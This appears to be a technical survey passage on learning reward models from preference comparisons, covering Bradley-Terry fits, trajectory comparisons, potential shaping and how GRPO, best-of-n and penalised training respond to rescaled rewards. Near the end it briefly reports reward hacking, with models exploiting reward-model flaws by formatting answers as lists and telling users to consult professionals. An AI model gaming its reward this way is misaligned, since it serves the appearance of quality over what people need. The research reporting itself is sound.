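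To recover magnitudes, we have to make assumptions that restrict these quantities, or measure them separately. If we assume no defaults and equal attention to every pair, we get the logistic link again.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Developers can fit Bradley-Terry scores to any comparisons, whatever produced the noise. Pukdee and colleagues work out when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer to a prompt must have a positive number h, such that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their h's. The score is then the logarithm of h. For three answers, the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating C.

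Even a judge who follows Thurstone's model exactly fails this test. If she picks A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, multiplying the odds gives 7.4 to 1 for A over C. Under Thurstone's model she picks A over C 89.1 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 8.2 to 1. Her choices do come from a single utility and a fixed link, but she fails because her link is normal and the test assumes a logistic one.

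Conversely, data can pass the test without measuring anyone's utility. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry form holds if and only if, for each prompt, the preferred answer comes from one source and the rejected answer comes independently from another. A developer could arrange this without any judge comparing answers, by labelling every answer from a strong model as preferred and every answer from a weak model as rejected. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the strong model's probability of producing it divided by the weak model's. If the strong model is four times as likely to produce it, the score is about 1.39.

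When the true choice probabilities do not have the Bradley-Terry form, fitting finds the scores that minimize the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If they do have this form and the model is flexible enough, fitting to unlimited data recovers the true probabilities for the pairs that appear.

This average can reverse a ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C. The judge usually picks the better item in every pair, but she pays far more attention to the difference between B and C. Suppose she picks A over B 59.9 per cent of the time, A over C also 59.9 per cent, and B over C 88.1 per cent. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than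 A because the frequent choices of B over C raise its score by more than the slight preference for A over B lowers it. If A and B appeared together twice as often as the other pairs, the same choice frequencies would put A first. The learned ranking can therefore depend on how often the developer shows each pair.

The paper also tests real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores left 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5 per cent on average. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. But the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence for it was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side.

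The paper's conclusion that no single score per model can explain these votes is too strong. The test uses log-odds, so a single utility with a non-logistic link function would fail it too. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce the misfit, as the paper acknowledges. The result is evidence against an exact Bradley-Terry form, but it doesn't show that varying attention is the cause.

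Fitting a model can also lose the order of two answers when the judge is perfectly consistent. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider answers so similar that a model can barely give them different scores. Suppose the two scores can differ by at most 0.01, and the judge always picks the first answer. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to her choice. With a gap of 0.01, the loss is 0.688 if the model ranks the answers correctly and 0.698 if it ranks them wrongly, so a model can reverse the order and still come very close to the lowest possible loss. Mohri and Zhong recommend requiring a minimum gap between the scores that grows with the difference in meaning between the answers. This protects the order, but part of each gap then comes from the developer's rule instead of the judge's choices.

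### One label per pair

So far we have assumed that we know how often the judge picks each item. In much of the data used to train reward models, each pair of answers appears once, with one label, so the observed frequency is always 0 or 100 per cent. If every answer appeared in only one pair and could have any score, the best fit would score each winner infinitely far above the loser.

A reward model can pool labels across pairs because it gives similar scores to similar answers. Suppose 1,000 different pairs each contain a short answer and a long one, and annotators pick the short answer in 731 of them. A model that scores answers only by length will score the short answers 1 point higher. But at least three situations would produce this count, and we could tell them apart only by asking annotators about the same pairs again.

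| What produces 731 out of 1,000 | Same judge contradicts herself on a repeat | Two judges disagree about a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge wavers over every pair | 39% of the time | 39% of the time |
| Each judge always picks the same length, but judges differ | Never | 39% of the time |
| All judges agree, but the better length depends on the prompt | Never | Never |

The 1-point gap reflects anyone's uncertainty only in the first situation. In the last, the short answer is clearly better for 731 prompts and clearly worse for 269, and the judges' choices don't show by how much. Repeating questions can also mislead, because a judge who remembers her first choice may stick to it.

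A single label carries very little information about how much better one item is. In the experiment with rotated bars, one label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Large and small differences favoured each side equally often, so knowing that someone chose the left bar barely helps in estimating the size. Even learning which item is better can take many labels when the judge is nearly undecided. According to a bound in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, if she picks the better of two items 51 per cent of the time, any method needs at least about 2,000 independent labels to identify it with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

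### Wavering or disagreement?

The middle row of the table matters because developers usually pool labels from many annotators. If 731 people out of 1,000 consistently prefer A to B, that frequency measures how many people prefer A, but not how strongly any of them does. Everyone could have a slight preference, or the 269 who prefer B could care far more than the 731 who prefer A.

Disagreement between people can still show how much better one item is on average, if we assume more about how their valuations vary. Kallus describes the noise in the model as variation in how individuals value an answer, around a shared mean. If this variation has the same distribution for every pair, the link function applies to the differences between the means, and the choice frequencies identify an average utility, in units of how much people differ.

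But people differ more about some things than others. They may all value the correction of a wrong date about equally, but vary widely in how much they like a political joke. Suppose the advantage of one answer over another follows a bell curve across people, with a standard deviation of 1 for the correction and 3 for the joke. If 73.1 per cent prefer the corrected answer and the same share prefer the answer with the joke, the average advantage is 0.62 for the correction and 1.85 for the joke. A model that assumes equal variation would give both the same average advantage. Asking everyone twice would confirm that people disagree with one another rather than waver, but it would not reveal how widely their valuations vary, because the choices of a person who is certain show only which answer she prefers.

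## What do comparisons of whole behaviours reveal about the reward of each step?

A judge can also compare stretches of behaviour, such as two ways of driving a van across town. Developers who train a system on such comparisons usually assume that every step earns a reward and that the judge prefers the stretch with the larger total. Under that assumption, a stretch is a bundle of steps, and comparing bundles with repeated items fixes the ratios of the items' values. But the environment limits which steps can follow which, so some bundles can't occur, and later steps usually count for less than earlier ones.

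### States, steps and returns

At each step, the system takes an action in its current state, which leads to a new state, sometimes at random. If it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it earns the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Some tasks end when the system reaches a terminal state and earns nothing more.

The return adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of successive steps:

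G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes each step count for less than the one before. An optimal policy has the highest possible average return. A fragment is any run of consecutive steps, including the empty run, whose return is 0. A full trajectory starts where the task starts and runs until the task ends, or for ever if it never does.

### A loop and an exit

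Suppose the system is in a state with two actions, loop and exit. Loop gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. Exit gives a reward of b and ends the task. The discount factor is 1/2. Looping n times has a return of 2 − 2/2ⁿ, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. Looping n times and then exiting has a return of 2 + (b − 2)/2ⁿ.

If b is above 2, every fragment that includes the exit is worth more than 2, and an earlier exit is worth more than a later one. A judge who makes no mistakes therefore ranks exiting at once first, then one loop and the exit, then two loops and the exit, and so on. The fragments without the exit rank below all of these, from longest to shortest. The ranking is the same for b = 2.5 and b = 100.

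Some monotone changes to the rewards alter the ranking. If we lower b from 2.5 to 1.8, the exit still has a higher reward than a loop, but looping once before exiting now has a return of 1.9 and ranks above exiting at once. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) makes the general point that a monotone transformation of step rewards may change the order of their sums, as squaring did with bundles. Even when b is below 2, the ranking does not determine its exact value. For example, all values between 1 and 1.5 place the exit between one loop and two, and they also rank the other fragments in the same order.

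If the exit is reliable, the system only needs to know that b is above 2, because it should then exit at once. But suppose the exit works only one time in ten, and otherwise ends the task without a reward. A failed attempt adds nothing to the return, so the ranking of fragments is still the same for every b above 2. Looping for ever is worth 2, and trying the exit is worth 0.1b on average, which is 0.25 if b is 2.5 and 10 if b is 100. The system should loop in the first case and try the exit in the second. The best choice changes at b = 20, but error-free comparisons of fragments can't show whether b is above or below 20. To find out, we would have to ask the judge whether she prefers looping for ever to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the exit's reward.

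The ranking is more informative if both steps can be repeated. Suppose the action that gives a reward of b also leads back to the same state, and b is above 1. Without discounting, her comparisons fix the ratio of the rewards, as they did for copies of items. With a discount factor of 1/2, each step of delay halves a reward's value. She then prefers a single step with reward b to three steps with rewards 1, b and 1 exactly when b is greater than 1 + b/2 + 1/4, which means b is above 2.5. Comparisons of other sequences give other thresholds, as close together as we like, so the ranking again fixes b.

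This no longer holds under heavier discounting. If γ is 1/10 and b is above 1.125, a sequence that starts with b beats any sequence that starts with 1, whatever follows. The judge then ranks sequences by the first place where they differ, as a dictionary orders words, and all such values of b give the same ranking.

### How much each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how ambiguous the reward remains under several kinds of data. They assume unlimited data, a finite number of states and actions, and a known discount factor below 1. In the noisy cases, they also assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with returns as the utilities and a known amount of noise.

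| What the judge compares | What stays free in the step rewards |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Nothing |
| Full trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping, with one potential for all starting states |
| Fragments, without noise | At least the unit, and at most every monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero, depending on the environment |
| Full trajectories, without noise | At least the unit and the same potential shaping |
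| Lotteries over full trajectories, without noise | The unit and the same potential shaping |

None of these comparisons constrains the rewards of steps that can't occur in the behaviours being compared. For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues don't determine exactly how ambiguous the reward remains.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine each step's reward exactly, because the judge can compare a single step with the empty fragment, and the log-odds of choosing the step are proportional to its reward. If we didn't know the size of the noise, we could determine the rewards only up to a choice of unit.

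Without noise, the same comparisons show only whether each reward is positive, negative or zero. Comparing single steps also gives the order of the rewards, so the rewards are determined at least up to a monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero. In some environments, they are determined much more precisely. Skalse and colleagues consider a state with two loops that give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. One step of the better loop ties with two steps of the other, so all reward functions that fit the comparisons must keep this ratio and can differ only in their unit.

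Their example of the greatest freedom is less convincing because it has only one step with a non-zero reward, so changing that reward is the same as changing the unit. A state with two exits, with rewards 1 and b, shows the freedom better. No fragment can contain both exits, so every b above 1 gives the same ranking. The loop and the exit lie between these extremes, since the ranking is the same for every b above 2 but changes if b falls below 2.

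The theorems assume unlimited data, and a model fitted to a limited sample can do worse. Yu generated comparisons from the true returns in four simulated control tasks, then fitted a reward for each step to those comparisons. The fitted rewards agreed with at least 99 per cent of the comparisons in two walking and running tasks, but with only 80 per cent when the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum and 70 per cent when it was to land a spacecraft. A judge who added up rewards would have given the same labels, so these errors can occur even when the judge is consistent.

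### Potential shaping

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state adds its discounted potential to the return, and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the return changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a full trajectory it changes only by −Φ(s₀), because terminal states have potential 0.

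If all starting states have the same potential, potential shaping changes the total reward of every full trajectory by the same amount. Comparing full trajectories, or lotteries over them, therefore can't detect the change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping also never changes which policies are optimal.

In the example of the loop and the reliable exit, suppose b is 2.5 and we give the looping state a potential of 4. The reward for each loop becomes 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and the reward for exiting becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The return from looping forever falls from 2 to −2, and the return from exiting at once falls from 2.5 to −1.5, so exiting is still better by 0.5. Comparisons of full trajectories alone therefore can't show whether the reward for a loop is positive or negative. Comparing a single loop with the empty fragment would show which it is.

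Programmers sometimes shape rewards on purpose, to guide a system that would otherwise get no reward until it reached a distant goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) treats the potential as an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, and stresses that in tasks of finite length, terminal states must have potential 0. To see why, suppose b is 1, so that looping forever, worth 2, is better than exiting. Giving the terminal state a potential of 10 would add 5 to the reward for exiting, and the system would exit instead.

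Developers can also learn rewards by watching an expert perform the task. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such demonstrations do not determine rewards in situations that never arise, and do not rule out potential shaping, even if starting states have different potentials. Demonstrations determine even less if the reward of a step also depends on where the step leads. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and earns 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Swapping the two rewards keeps the average at 2, so the expert behaves the same way. But in an environment where the action leads to the first state 90 per cent of the time, it is worth 3.6 under the original rewards and 0.4 under the swapped ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can make the learned reward almost arbitrary wherever the two environments differ. A judge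 who compares fragments sees each outcome separately, so she can tell us which is better.

### Why noiseless comparisons reveal less

A judge's mistakes can reveal distances if they become rarer as the difference in value grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model with unit noise, she chooses the exit over a single loop 82 per cent of the time if b is 2.5 and practically always if b is 100, while a perfect judge always chooses the exit for either value of b.

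Discounting helps us avoid such extreme frequencies. If b is 100, the return is 3.53 for looping six times before exiting and 2.77 for looping seven times, so she should choose the earlier exit 68 per cent of the time. If b is 2.5, the two returns are almost equal, so she should choose the earlier exit only 50.1 per cent of the time. We can therefore measure a large reward by comparing behaviours in which it comes late.

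This works only if she discounts exactly as we assume and her errors follow the logistic curve. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons would not hold for many other forms of noise. They also find that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that noiseless comparisons may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance, as with the unreliable exit.

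### Fragments of equal length

The theorem for noisy fragments also relies on comparisons between fragments of different lengths, but developers often show judges two clips of the same length. As with bundles of equal size, these comparisons can't be used to tell whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step.

The zero point of the reward can change which policy is optimal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which the system loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. An optimal policy takes the shortest route. If we add 2 to every reward, each step earns a point and an optimal policy avoids the goal forever. Comparisons of equal-length clips fit both versions equally well, whether or not the judge makes errors. In their own experiments, learned rewards performed catastrophically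 in such tasks without a correction. Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is one reason researchers often make all episodes the same length, since a constant then adds the same amount to every episode.

If each clip contains only one step, the comparisons also don't determine the discount factor. Suppose each step of the loop gives a reward of 1 and the reliable exit gives 1.5. With a discount factor of 1/10, looping forever is worth about 1.11, so the system should exit, but with a discount factor of 1/2, looping forever is worth 2, so it should stay.

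### Do people judge behaviour by its return?

Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the reward function penalises the scrape, but most people would probably prefer the second.

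They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Let V*(s) be the average return of an optimal policy that starts in state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the average return of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. In their model, the logistic curve turns the difference in regret between two clips into the probability of a choice.

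When the exit works one time in ten and b is 2.5, looping has no regret and trying the exit has a regret of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. If b is 100, trying the exit has no regret and looping once has a regret of 4, because the best policy is worth 10 and looping first reduces this to 6. A judge who goes by regret therefore prefers the loop in the first case and the attempt in the second, even if the attempt she saw failed. Her choice shows whether b is above or below 20.

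Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, with or without noise. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state. Comparisons of returns lack this guarantee. In their example, an even gamble either wins some amount or loses 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9, yet in both cases winning ranks above declining, and declining above losing.

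Identifying the optimal policies is a weaker result than identifying the rewards. A judge who goes by regret and makes no errors gives the same ranking for every b below 20. If we later improved the exit so that it worked half the time, the best choice would change at b = 4 instead, and we couldn't tell from her earlier comparisons whether b was 3 or 10.

Regret is also closely related to potential shaping. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a step with its sign reversed is

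R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s),

which is the reward after shaping with V* as the potential. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers fit a sum of rewards. With a reliable exit and b = 2.5, the fitted model would give the loop −0.25 and the exit 0, instead of 1 and 2.5. An optimal policy for these numbers still exits at once, but they measure the quality of each decision and no longer what the judge gains from each step.

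### What people do when they compare clips

To test their model, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van moves across a grid. Each move costs a dollar or two, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then had the players compare pairs of short clips. After removing players who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

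Regret predicted these preferences better than return did, though neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choice people actually made. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

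With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often when there were few comparisons. The game involved no chance, so the experiment couldn't show whether people prefer good decisions or lucky outcomes.

Someone who judges by regret has to know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) notes this difficulty and proposes a model between return and regret, which accounts for where a clip ends but requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* acknowledges that regret doesn't describe everyone's preferences, but says return alone is rarely accurate for clips.

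People's choices also depend on what they are shown and trained to calculate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone the rewards of the delivery game, then showed some people each clip's return and others its regret. Both groups' choices became more consistent with the quantity they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. In another experiment, training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect.

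People trained to use return in the delivery game still followed it more closely than an untrained group when they judged a different game. People trained to use regret did not follow regret more closely than the untrained group, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them. A closer fit to a model also did not guarantee a better reward. Training people to use return made their choices fit the return model better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

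These differences matter less for the usual training of language models, which treats a whole answer as one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect them to matter more as developers train models on longer sequences of decisions. A developer who estimates the reward of each step from people's comparisons of such sequences would need to know whether people judged the results, the decisions or something else.

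### When do preferences over behaviour add up?

Some preferences over behaviour don't come from step rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a judge who compares lotteries over finite trajectories and satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. She therefore has a utility for each trajectory, but the axioms don't connect it to the individual steps.

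They next assume memorylessness, which means that what has already happened never changes which continuation is better. It follows that

u(step, then continuation) = r(step) + m(step) × u(continuation),

where m is positive. To see why, consider all the lotteries over continuations of a given step. The judge ranks them in the same way whether or not the step comes first, so the two utilities must be related by a positive affine transformation. Its constants are r and m. If m is the same for every step, it is a discount factor, but memorylessness also allows some steps to shrink or magnify the value of everything after them.

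A plain sum of rewards requires m to be 1 for every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain this from a stronger axiom, additivity, one consequence of which we can test directly. We offer the judge two lotteries:

- an even chance of the step followed by the continuation, or of nothing
- an even chance of the step alone, or of the continuation alone

The first lottery has an average utility of (r + m·u)/2 and the second has (r + u)/2, where u is the utility of the continuation, so she is indifferent exactly when m = 1 or u = 0. For example, if the loop's reward r is 1, u is 2 and m is 1/2, the averages are 1 and 1.5, so she prefers the second lottery.

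Under additivity, the step rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Lotteries over full trajectories left potential shaping undetermined as well as the scale. Here, the judge also compares trajectories that can start and stop anywhere, including the empty trajectory, and these comparisons fix the potentials.

A judge who rates a drive only by its worst moment violates memorylessness. She prefers a pleasant drive to a slightly bumpy one, but after a near-collision she doesn't care which kind of driving follows. A model can still fit step rewards to her comparisons, but their sum won't represent her preferences. We could solve this by including the value of the worst moment so far in the state. The reward of a step would then be the negative of the amount by which it lowers that value.

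In other tasks, such as chess, only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the utility of a trajectory is then the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first, and that the potentials are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Potential shaping without discounting gives the same formula when the original rewards are all zero. But shaping requires every terminal state to have potential 0, whereas here terminal states have different potentials and the player tries to reach one with a high potential.

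## Which training methods need only the order of the answers?

In the usual training of language models, the only reward is the score of the whole answer. Suppose a developer knows that a judge ranks three answers to a prompt from best to worst as A, B, C, but doesn't know whether to score them (3, 2, 1), (3, 2.9, 1) or (100, 2, 1). Only some training methods give the same result for all three lists, so we can sort the methods by which transformations of the scores don't change the result. In the examples below, the language model initially gives A 20 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 50 per cent.

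### Choosing the best of n answers

A developer can get better answers without further training by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives how often this method returns each answer, assuming there are no ties. With four samples, it returns C only if all four are C, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent. It returns B or C only if none is A, which has probability 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. So it returns B 35 per cent of the time and A 59 per cent. The calculation uses the order of the answers and how often the model gives them, but not their scores, so no monotone transformation changes the result.

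*Whether or Where?* (2026) examines when sampling more answers and choosing the highest-scoring one starts to make the chosen answer worse, which can happen if the highest-scoring answers are not really the best. The average true value of the chosen answer depends on the reward model only through its ranking, so no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change that average or repair a bad reward model in this setting.

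Developers also use this method to make training data. In one design, the preferred answer is the best of n samples and the rejected one is an independent sample. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that a reward model fitted to such pairs keeps the true ranking. Pukdee and colleagues show that each score is the logarithm of how much more often the answer appears as the best of n than as a single sample. With four samples, A appears 2.95 times as often, B 1.16 times and C 0.125 times, so A scores 0.94 above B and B scores 2.23 above C. These gaps depend on the starting model and the number of samples, not on how much better A is than B.

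### Updates from a group of answers

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

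*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that positive affine transformations of the scores don't affect the advantages. If every score t becomes ct + d, the mean m becomes cm + d and the standard deviation s becomes cs, so c and d cancel in the advantage (t − m)/s. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms this numerically. Conversely, each score equals the mean plus the advantage times the standard deviation, so two lists of scores with the same advantages can differ only in their unit and zero point.

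Other monotone transformations can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. If a group contains each answer once, B has an advantage of 0 under the scores (3, 2, 1), 0.65 under (3, 2.9, 1) and −0.70 under (100, 2, 1). Training therefore makes B more likely if the developer chooses the second set of scores and less likely if the developer chooses the third.

Groups of two are an exception because the better answer always gets 1 and the other −1, so only the order counts. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) both make this point. Vojnovic and Yun also show that in very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average score, measured in standard deviations.

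Standardising also magnifies trivial differences. *ViRA* (2026) works out the advantages when all but one of the answers in a group tie. In a group of 12, the remaining answer gets an advantage of −3.32 if it scores lower than the others, no matter how small the difference.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace the standardised scores with ranks. The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them, so A, B and C get 2, 0 and −2 under any scores that fit the ranking. They argue that reward models, because they learn from comparisons, are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising and chat. Scores were higher than with GRPO throughout training, and an AI judge preferred the rank-trained model's answers at most stages. But with eight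 answers per prompt, as in these experiments, the average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for standardised scores. This makes the updates larger, which may explain some of the faster progress.

### Training with a penalty

The standard objective from the first section is the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of answer y. The best policy is

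π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, we solve this for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective for any policy π, it becomes

β log Z − β × (divergence of π from π*).

The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Adding a constant to every score leaves all such gaps the same, and any other change alters at least one of them. So with β fixed, the result is unchanged only by added constants. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, however, so a developer who finds β by trial and error doesn't need to know the unit. (GRPO often includes a penalty as well, but because it standardises the scores first, doubling them doesn't weaken the penalty.)

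| Method | Transformations that don't matter | Scores (3, 2, 1) | Scores (3, 2.9, 1) | Scores (100, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four: share of A, B, C | All monotone ones | 59%, 35%, 6% | 59%, 35%, 6% | 59%, 35%, 6% |
| Ranks: advantage of B | All monotone ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO: advantage of B | Positive affine ones | 0 | 0.65 | −0.70 |
| Penalty with β = 1: share of A, B, C | Added constants | 53%, 29%, 18% | 37%, 50%, 13% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

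In the middle column, penalised training produces B more often than A, although A is better, because B was more common to begin with and the scores barely differ. The ranking guarantees only that A's probability grows by a larger factor than B's, and B's by a larger factor than C's.

A Bradley-Terry fit also determines utilities up to an added constant for each prompt, which is enough for penalised training if the fit's assumptions about noise are right.

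### Is the order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to be right up to a monotone transformation, because its purpose is to identify good answers. Their criterion, order consistency, is that the reward model should rank any two answers as the true reward does. Nobody observes the true reward, so they aim for agreement with the annotators' labels and assume that annotators are right more often when the answers differ more in true reward.

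A model that agrees with almost all the labels provably also gets most of the true order right, but the guarantee is loose. Agreement with 99 per cent of labels guarantees the right order for at most 60 per cent of pairs, although the real share may be much higher.

Order consistency allows a simpler method than Bradley-Terry. We split up the pairs, label each preferred answer a win and each rejected answer a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won. The predicted log-odds of a win are the answer's score. If all answers face the same mix of opponents, better answers win more often and the scores rank them correctly. If the mix differs, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose A is compared only with B and wins 60 per cent of the time, while B is compared equally often with A and C and beats C 95 per cent of the time. B then wins 67.5 per cent of its comparisons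 and gets a higher score than A.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and varying amounts of data and noise. Existing reward models provided the labels in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

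They judged each reward model by the best of 500 answers, because reinforcement learning in so many set-ups would have taken too much computation. The argument above shows that the order is enough for that method, so their results are not evidence that it is enough for others. Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores are 3, 2 and 1 and each answer meets the other two equally often. The classifier's scores are then 1.42, 0 and −1.42. Best of n gives the same result with either set of scores, but penalised training with β = 1 produces A 66 per cent of the time with the classifier's scores and 53 per cent with the Bradley-Terry scores. Their claim that a monotone transformation won't affect the results of optimisation therefore holds for best of n and for unconstrained training, but not for training with a fixed penalty.

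The sizes of the scores also affect how long training takes, with or without a penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the answers a model is likely to write all have similar scores. As the variance of those scores shrinks, the minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

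For example, suppose a model writes B and C equally often and A almost never. When we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, the list (3, 2, 1) puts B 0.5 above C, while (100, 2, 1) puts it only 0.01 above. Both lists rank the answers perfectly, but the variance is about 2,450 times smaller with the second, which makes the minimum time about 13 times longer. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward model could even work better than the true reward if it separated likely answers more widely.

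### Choosing a transformation

If many sets of scores fit the comparisons, a developer can choose among them by their effect on training. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) look for the best transformation of Bradley-Terry scores for penalised training.

1. They set a goal. The trained model should write answers as the starting model would if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y should then be proportional to π₀(y) × P(y is good), or π₀(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β) if we want to adjust the strength.
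2. Penalised training with a reward u gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y) exp(u(y)/β). The two match if u(y) = log P(y is good).
3. They count an answer as good if the judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ is the logistic curve and r_ref is the score of the reference answer.

The transformed reward is therefore

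u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

When r is far below the reference, u rises about as fast as r, but when r is far above it, u levels off just below 0, so further improvements in r barely increase u.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability, relative to the first, by 999/99, or about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that people would see much difference between two such answers, or that a learned reward model could reliably tell them apart.

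Subtracting the reference answer's score, r_ref, also keeps the choice of zero on the scale from affecting training. Bradley-Terry scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the data for a prompt exactly as well as −7, −8 and −9. Penalised training on the raw scores gives the same result for both lists, because the constant cancels. But if we apply log σ without a reference, the gaps between scores become 0.08 and 0.19 for the first list and stay almost exactly 1 for the second. The result then depends on a constant that the comparisons do not determine and that may differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting r_ref first removes this constant because both scores include it.

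Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference to the results, as expected from a method that ignores added constants. Using log σ without a reference gave worse results than using raw scores.

The full transformation worked well on small models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Across many penalty strengths, it always gave a higher win rate than the raw scores for the same distance from the starting model. It also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. With raw scores, for instance, the models learned to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a professional.

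### Adding scores for different qualities

Developers often add several scores for the same answer, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The order of the totals depends on the units of each score. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 1 and 2, so A leads by 4 to 3. If we triple the harmlessness scores, B leads by 7 to 6. *MO-GRPO* proves that GRPO's preference between two answers can reverse in this way, and the same is true of best-of-n. Knowing the order of the answers on each quality isn't enough for any of these methods.

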